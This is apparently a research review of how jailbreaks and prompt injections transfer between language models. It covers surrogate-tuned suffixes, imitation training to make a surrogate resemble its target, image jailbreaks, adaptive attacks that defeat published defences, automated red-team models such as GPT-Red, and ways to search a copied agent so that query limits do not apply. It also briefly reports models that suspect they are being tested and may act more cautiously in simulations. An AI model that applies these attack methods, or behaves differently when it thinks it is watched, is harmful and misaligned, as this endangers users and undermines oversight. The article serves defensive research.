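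Models from different developers respond similarly to ordinary prose because they learn from much of the same text. This shared training does little to make them respond alike to strings of odd tokens that none of them has seen. Chlenski and colleagues found that models already agreed much less about the effect of a single word than about the effect of a sentence. Safety training also makes models differ in how they respond to the inputs attackers use. Either cause could explain the drop that Hofer and colleagues found outside the Qwen family.

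The target also receives a different input from the one the attacker tuned. Its software adds different system instructions and a different chat template, and its tokeniser may split the suffix into different tokens. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) measured the overlap between tokenisers' vocabularies. Of the 100,263 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 99% also exist in Qwen's and 100% in Llama 3's. Only 12% of Llama 3's tokens exist in Llama 2's much smaller vocabulary. Tokenisers with a shared vocabulary are more likely to split a string the same way, but they can still split it differently.

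Combined with the jailbreak rates that Huang and colleagues reported, these figures suggest that transfer depended far more on how well the target resisted jailbreaks than on how many tokens it shared with the surrogate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same vocabulary, yet the best suffix from Llama-3 worked on 50% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and on none to GPT-4. The best Llama-3 suffix also worked on 94% of requests to Vicuna-v1.5, which is built on Llama 2 and uses its tokeniser rather than Llama-3's.

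*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tests suffixes that make a model reason for longer than it needs to. Suffixes tuned on a Qwen model worked better on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ than those tuned on a Llama model. The paper suggests this is because both targets share Qwen's tokeniser. But QwQ is also a Qwen model, so it shares more than a tokeniser with the model used for tuning. Isolating the tokeniser's effect would require closely matched models that differ only in how they split text.

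### Training a surrogate to resemble its target

If similar models share weaknesses, an attacker might make a better surrogate by training it to imitate the target. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested both parts of this idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

To measure similarity, they gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 other prompts lay closest to each one in its activations. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of links between neighbouring prompts in models $A$ and $B$, their similarity is

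$$
\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}
$$

Rotating a model's internal coordinates leaves these links unchanged, so the measure can detect a shared arrangement that comparing activations directly would miss. The measure uses no harmful prompts, so two models do not count as similar merely because they refuse the same requests.

The team then tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, made by applying 33 known methods to 313 harmful requests, and sampled ten answers to each prompt. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by its average score over the ten answers, and counted it as successful on the target model if its best answer there scored at least 0.5 out of 1. Repeated sampling made a large difference, since for nearly one prompt in five the ten answers included both the lowest and highest possible scores.

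For the most similar pairs of models, an attack's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other well. The same was true of some dissimilar pairs, so similarity appears to be sufficient but not necessary for good prediction. The relationship between similarity and prediction was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, giving 15 pairs.

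Angell and colleagues calculated the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed. This differs from the success rate on the target, because a target that resisted 99% of the jailbreaks could still score high if the few that worked were the strongest on the source. The result shows that attacks that are stronger on one model tend to be stronger on similar models, but it is weaker evidence of how often those attacks succeed.

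The imitation experiment comes closer to testing a cause. Angell and colleagues trained three open "student" models on answers that "teacher" models from other families gave to 52,000 harmless prompts. They also included each student's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safety training. Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when Qwen2.5-14B learned from Gemma-2-27B. This means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59.

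After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher. This was true for both the fixed set and the GCG suffixes tuned on the student. An attacker could do something similar with a proprietary model, since the method only requires ordinary questions that don't look like an attack.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate similarity as the cause. It counted only jailbreaks that exceeded a set strength on the student, and training may have changed which ones qualified. If learning to refuse made the student harder to break, the jailbreaks that still worked would be stronger on average and would transfer better to any model. A useful control would train the same student on a third model's answers and check whether transfer to the original teacher rises just as much. All three teachers were open models, so it is unclear how much such training would help attacks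 on GPT-5 or Claude.

### Fitting the surrogate's exact wording

GCG optimises a suffix to make the surrogate produce one particular sentence. Another model might comply in different words, so the optimisation can fit the suffix to details that matter only for the surrogate. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to loosen the requirement for an exact sentence.

The first change was to tell the model in the prompt how to begin its answer, so that the tuned tokens no longer had to produce an opening the model would not naturally use. The second was to score only the first few tokens of the target sentence. Later tokens often depend on how a model formats its answers. Llama-3 and Gemma, for example, tend to bold the heading of a first step, while Llama-2 does not, and a search that scores every token penalises these harmless differences.

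They tuned prefixes of 100 tokens on Llama-3-8B using 20 harmful requests, then tested them on 200. The table shows averages over three searches.

| Model (success rate in %, 2025) | GCG | Opening stated in prompt | Fewer tokens scored | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (surrogate) | 31.5 | 51.0 | 25.8 | 85.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8 | 88.1 | 10.2 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5 | 87.8 | 24.8 | 87.5 |
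| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8 | 63.2 | 35.0 | 72.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0 | 54.0 | 20.3 | 58.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.3 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 10.7 |
| Average of the seven targets | 18.4 | 44.8 | 14.1 | 50.3 |

Most of the gain came from stating the opening in the prompt. That instruction is written by hand and works on the target directly, so part of the gain may not come from the tuned tokens. The paper's comparison does not include a test of the instruction on its own. In the 2023 experiment, a similar instruction without a suffix raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by a few percentage points.

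It is also unclear how much the changes reduced overfitting, because they made the attack much stronger on the surrogate too. Average retention was 58% with plain GCG and 59% with both changes. With Llama-2-7B as the surrogate instead, retention rose from 40% to 64%, which is better evidence that the looser objective specifically helps transfer.

The number of scored tokens mattered most for well-defended targets. When the search scored only two tokens, attacks optimised on Llama-3 worked on Llama-2 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% when it scored the whole sentence. Success on the surrogate fell by a much smaller proportion, from 85.2% to 71.8%, and success on Qwen2-7B hardly changed. These figures are noisy. For what appears to be the same full-sentence setting, the table gives 4.7% on Llama-2 and 51.0% on the surrogate, with standard deviations of about 8 and 25 percentage points.

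Hofer and colleagues' injections had a similar target, a fixed sentence in which the agent announces the attacker's action. Scoring only the start of that sentence might have made their strings less specific to Qwen, but also less reliable, since an agent that begins the right sentence must still call the right tool with the right arguments.

### UltraBreak and the role of size

Images give an optimiser more freedom than text because it can adjust every pixel by a tiny amount, but they also make overfitting easier. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts more like an internal change than an input, because many models convert images into the language model's internal coordinates using a separate component that differs between models.

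*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces UltraBreak, an attack designed to reduce this overfitting. It tunes a single image to work with many harmful requests. During tuning, it repeatedly moves, rotates and rescales the image, and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so that fragile patterns stop working. It also rewards answers close to the target in meaning, even if the wording differs. The resulting images contain shapes that resemble letters, which many models have learned to read.

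The surrogate was Qwen2-VL-7B. The table shows results on AdvBench requests, including versions of the attack without the image or without the constraints on it.

| Model (success rate in %, 2026) | Request alone | Attack text, no image | Unconstrained image | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (surrogate) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 27.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
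| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.4 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 21.4 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 |

The unconstrained image worked almost as well as the full attack on the surrogate but much less well on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V-9B. This is direct evidence that overfitting can prevent transfer, since only the tuning method changed, not the surrogate or targets. The LLaVA results show why a text-only baseline matters, because the attack's text succeeded 91.2% of the time alone and 92.9% with the image, so the image contributed almost nothing.

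UltraBreak had little or no effect on frontier models. It raised the success rate on GPT-5 from 24% to 26% and lowered it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 30% to 20%. All the rates in this test are multiples of 2%, which would fit a set of 50 requests. If so, the rates changed by one request on GPT-5 and five on Claude. The starting rates were probably high because the requests were mild, since the team left out the most harmful ones when it tested other commercial models. Two older image attacks also lowered the rate on Claude, so a suspicious image may make the model more likely to refuse.

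Cui and colleagues attribute these failures to scale. They describe the frontier models as at least an order of magnitude larger than the surrogate, and cite their own test, in which they tuned images on the 2B and 7B versions of Qwen2-VL and tried them on the 3B, 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and worsened with a larger target. They expect that still larger surrogates could break larger models, but lacked the computing power to try.

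The test covers only two surrogates and three targets from successive generations of one family, so it cannot show that size protects GPT-5 and Claude. Other results from Cui and colleagues suggest that size is far from the only factor. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GLM-4.1V-9B and LLaVA-1.6-7B are all close to the surrogate in size, yet the full attack's success rate against them ranged from 30.0% to 92.9%. LLaVA was also a weaker surrogate than the others, which they attribute to its poor safety training.

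UltraBreak did better on older or smaller commercial models. The success rate rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI and Anthropic made two of these models and also the two that resisted, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a change of developer is not enough to stop the attack. But the two that resisted are newer and more capable than GPT-4.1-nano and Claude 3 Haiku, and their safety training is probably better too. To separate the effect of size from that of training, the team would need to test a small, recently trained model. GPT-5-mini is one, and Hofer and colleagues' text injections failed on it just as they did on GPT-5.

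## Attacks replayed against defences and attacks made for them

The injections that Hofer and colleagues tuned on Qwen3-4B worked on GPT-5-mini less than 2% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that a standard handwritten injection from AgentDojo never worked on that model. They then searched for injections against GPT-5-mini itself, and in 75% of the test cases they found one that worked. A model can therefore resist almost every attack made for other targets and still be easy to hijack for an attacker who targets it directly.

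The same problem affects ordinary security testing. Developers often test a new model or defence by replaying a stored set of known attacks. This is a transfer test, because people wrote or tuned those attacks for earlier targets. For a single test case, let $J(x)$ equal 1 if the text $x$ hijacks the agent and 0 if it does not. Let $S$ be the stored set and $A$ the larger set of texts that an attacker could find with the time and money available. Since $A$ contains everything in $S$,

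$$\max_{x \in S} J(x) \le \max_{x \in A} J(x)$$

One success in $S$ proves that the agent is vulnerable, but a score of zero reveals little about the rest of $A$.

### Twelve defences under new attacks

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

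Nasr and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger relative of the model that Checkpoint-GCG's suffix hijacked. AgentDojo's stored attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the new attacks succeeded 96% of the time. They also tested Data Sentinel, which asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming data, and suspects an injection if the model fails to repeat it. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. In the team's tests, the attack success rate against it was as low as 1% for stored attacks and above 95% for new ones.

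The table shows how much these contrasts depend on the underlying model. The first number in each cell is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard template. The second is the share of 80 test cases in which a search found at least one working injection within 800 queries. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside data. PIGuard and Google's Model Armor scan for injections.

| Defence (template → search, %, 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
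|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 23 → 95 | 0 → 84 |

The 1% for Spotlighting matches the result on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which already had training against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard template worked 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so Spotlighting gave hardly any protection for a new attack to defeat. The rate above 95% leaves out GPT-5-mini, where Spotlighting lowered the search's success from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than chance would normally produce in 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind add no robustness, which fits the other three models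 better than it fits GPT-5-mini.

### Repetition, feedback and knowledge of the defence

The two numbers in each cell differ in more than how well the attack fits the target. The template gets one text per case, while the search gets up to 800 tries. If every try against GPT-5-mini had the same small chance of working, 0.17% would be enough to produce roughly the observed rate:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0017)^{800} \approx 0.74$$

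But the median successful search would then have needed about 270 queries, whereas the actual median was 58. Either the search used failed attempts to improve later ones, or some cases were much easier than others.

A test at OpenAI separates the effect of feedback from that of repetition more cleanly. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker model the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could read earlier results. The sequence succeeded more often, especially when the number of queries was large. The task was simpler than hijacking an agent, because the attacker had to make a model break its developer's instructions through a message in the conversation.

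Knowing how the defence works also helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker model had no information about MELON and in 95% when it had a full description. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an attacker with such knowledge "defense-adaptive" and one who refines an attack by querying the target "iterative-adaptive". Someone who tunes an injection on a surrogate can still know how the defence works, but does not refine the attack by querying the target.

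Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside data. In most of their scenarios, no amount of tuning would let an injection change such a plan. However, these agents can handle fewer tasks, since many requests require an agent to read something before it can decide what to do next.

### Gradients, search, reinforcement learning and people

The team chose the attack it expected to work best on each defence, so its results can't be used to rank the methods. It used GCG, a gradient-based attack, only against RPO, a jailbreak defence, and not against any injection defence. Against RPO, GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. The team considers gradient methods still too unreliable and recommends attacks that work directly with text.

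Reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case the team tried. The attacker model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each example, and its weights changed as it learned. Its score was based on the probability the target assigned to a chosen phrase, and many proprietary models do not provide such probabilities.

The search needed less access and, like TAP, used one language model to write new attempts and another to rate the results. Against detectors, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score, which would help a real attacker but might not be available. Many successful injections presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete for the user, the same approach that worked on GPT-5 for Hofer and colleagues.

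More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and as a group they did better than the search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that allow a comparison, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares a crowd with a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

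The competition also shows that averages can be misleading. In the published results for GPT-5-mini, no more than 1.4% of submissions worked in any challenge, with or without a defence. Most people who attacked the model failed, but at least one succeeded.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with replayed and adaptive attacks. Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the Gray Swan competition, and none worked after they corrected a grading error. They then ran GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker model, in a copy of the same competition and let it query the target. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of scenarios it eventually broke could be much higher, because it could make several attempts at each one.

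GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. During training it earned a reward for each valid hijacking, while a varied group of defender models earned rewards for resisting and for finishing the user's task. GPT-Red could change one tool response or a few unprotected files, and could test drafts before submitting a final attack. Without this training, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors against GPT-5.1 when it had to write an attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could test drafts on the target.

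MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes how GPT-Red tries several versions of a new attack to find the most efficient one for a particular scenario. In an early experiment, GPT-Red trained against nine models, and the attacks it found for one did not always work on the other eight. But one of its strategies, writing text that imitates the target's own reasoning, worked on a wide range of models. Ye and colleagues discovered the same strategy independently. It seems that a strategy can transfer between models even when the exact wording of an attack does not.

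A replay can also be a demanding test if the stored attacks are strong. Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. On these attacks and on held-out kinds of task, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. Grading errors account for some of the failures. Even so, the human attacks never worked, and this contrast shows that a score on a fixed set depends heavily on who made the attacks and for which model.

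OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's announcement of the same project, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. In a direct injection, the attacker is a participant in the conversation who tries to override higher-ranked instructions, so this rate does not apply to text planted in an email or web page. OpenAI had also trained Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, so the rate is a poor guide to how other attackers would fare. *Climbing the Hill* used an attacker model that OpenAI had no part in training, and it broke Sol in 7.3% of cases within ten attempts. In a post about defending its Atlas browser agent, OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge that it expects to work on for years.

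According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection evaluation in the document, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's summary is hard to interpret because it gives no rates for injections and does not specify whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive. If a tester replays attacks tuned on an older model, the newer one will look more robust even when the two are equally easy to hijack.

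### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

A large set of stored attacks may contain little variety. He and colleagues ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, then trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. PISmith had succeeded 68.75% of the time and RL-Hammer 33.39%, yet the copy trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks hijacked it in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

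*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives the counts behind these rates. PISmith supplied 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282, and attacks succeeded against the two copies in 19 and 11 of 40 tasks, respectively. The difference of eight tasks has a standard error of about four, so chance could explain much of it, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The 40 tasks were also hard to defend, since simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained model.

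He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. A tool rewarded for successful attacks tends to reuse the first strategy that works. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. OpenAI had described a similar tendency in earlier automated attackers, and Wallace and colleagues saw it when they trained GPT-Red's predecessors against a single defender.

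He and colleagues studied attacks as training material, but the same repetition would weaken them as a test. A model that had learned to recognise a handful of strategies could resist nearly all of thousands of attacks and remain vulnerable to other strategies. Their system, PIPETTE, gives the attacker model extra reward for successes that earlier strategies cannot explain. After two small models were trained on the results, standard injections worked against them less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

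### The model and the product around it

A provider can place several defences around a model. Filters scan inputs and outputs, the product may ask the user to confirm a payment, and monitoring systems look for suspicious accounts. AgentDojo's template hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% of the time without the PIGuard detector and 0% with it. A researcher who saw only the second result might mistake the detector's effect for robustness in the model and conclude that the template does not transfer to Gemini.

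Researchers who test a proprietary model through an API usually supply the agent's software themselves. They can see the model's answers and tool calls, but can't always tell what produced them. If the provider runs a filter on the API, it may return an identifiable error, as the outer filter on o1-mini did for Huang and colleagues. It may also return a refusal that looks like the model's own, which can make the model seem safer than it is. The test can also make the finished product seem less safe than it is, because the product's confirmation screens and filters are absent unless the researchers rebuild them, and slower measures, such as reviewing and closing accounts, may never take effect during a short experiment.

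When an attack fails to transfer from an open model to a closed one, the cause is hard to identify. A downloaded Qwen model has no hidden safeguards, while a proprietary service's response may depend on several. The name of the target can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. In the next version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic answers a blocked Fable request with an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A jailbreak test in those fields could therefore score a model that the tester did not mean to attack. These safeguards do not target prompt injection, so an injection that requests an ordinary payment would be less likely to trigger them.

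Help Net Security also reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were in a test than other recent Claude models did. If a model behaves more cautiously in an obvious simulation, an injection that fails in a benchmark could still work in a real inbox.

However, filters are unlikely to explain every failure. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 without its system-level protections, and about 96% of attempts still failed. The Gray Swan organisers asked developers to switch off external filters, and attacks from weak models still almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. In both cases, most of the resistance probably came from the models themselves.

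### How much protection the gap gives

If injections from a surrogate fail, the attacker has to query the real target, which costs money and leaves traces. A limit on queries would make this harder. Half of the successful searches by Nasr and colleagues against GPT-5-mini needed more than 58 queries, so a strict limit of 58 would have cut the success rate from 75% to about 38%. Nasr and colleagues defeated every detector they tested, but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. However, detectors can also keep a model from completing ordinary tasks. One made by the company Protect AI reduced the share that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

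An attacker can avoid query limits on the victim's agent by buying access to the same model, building a similar agent and searching for an injection there. A search of 58 queries is small for a developer's account, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro the median was 13. The provider could still notice the search, but would have to pick out a few dozen odd requests from developers' ordinary testing. Nasr and colleagues also argue that a defence should not count as secure merely because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of processors.

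GPT-Red attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office in this way. The machine was run by an Andon Labs AI agent. GPT-Red practised on a simulation that closely resembled the real system, then sent its finished attack to the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The simulation was in effect a surrogate for the whole product, and a far better one than a small open model from another company would be.

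Most attackers have less information about their target than GPT-Red had. It had a description of the vending system, and in training it usually had access to the user's latest message. The searches by Nasr and colleagues also tuned each injection for a known request. Someone who plants text on a public web page may know neither the request nor which model will process the text. The success rates of adaptive attacks overestimate how often that attacker would succeed, and the failure of injections to transfer between models is a real obstacle. That failure protects a company much less if an attacker can identify, copy and study its agent.
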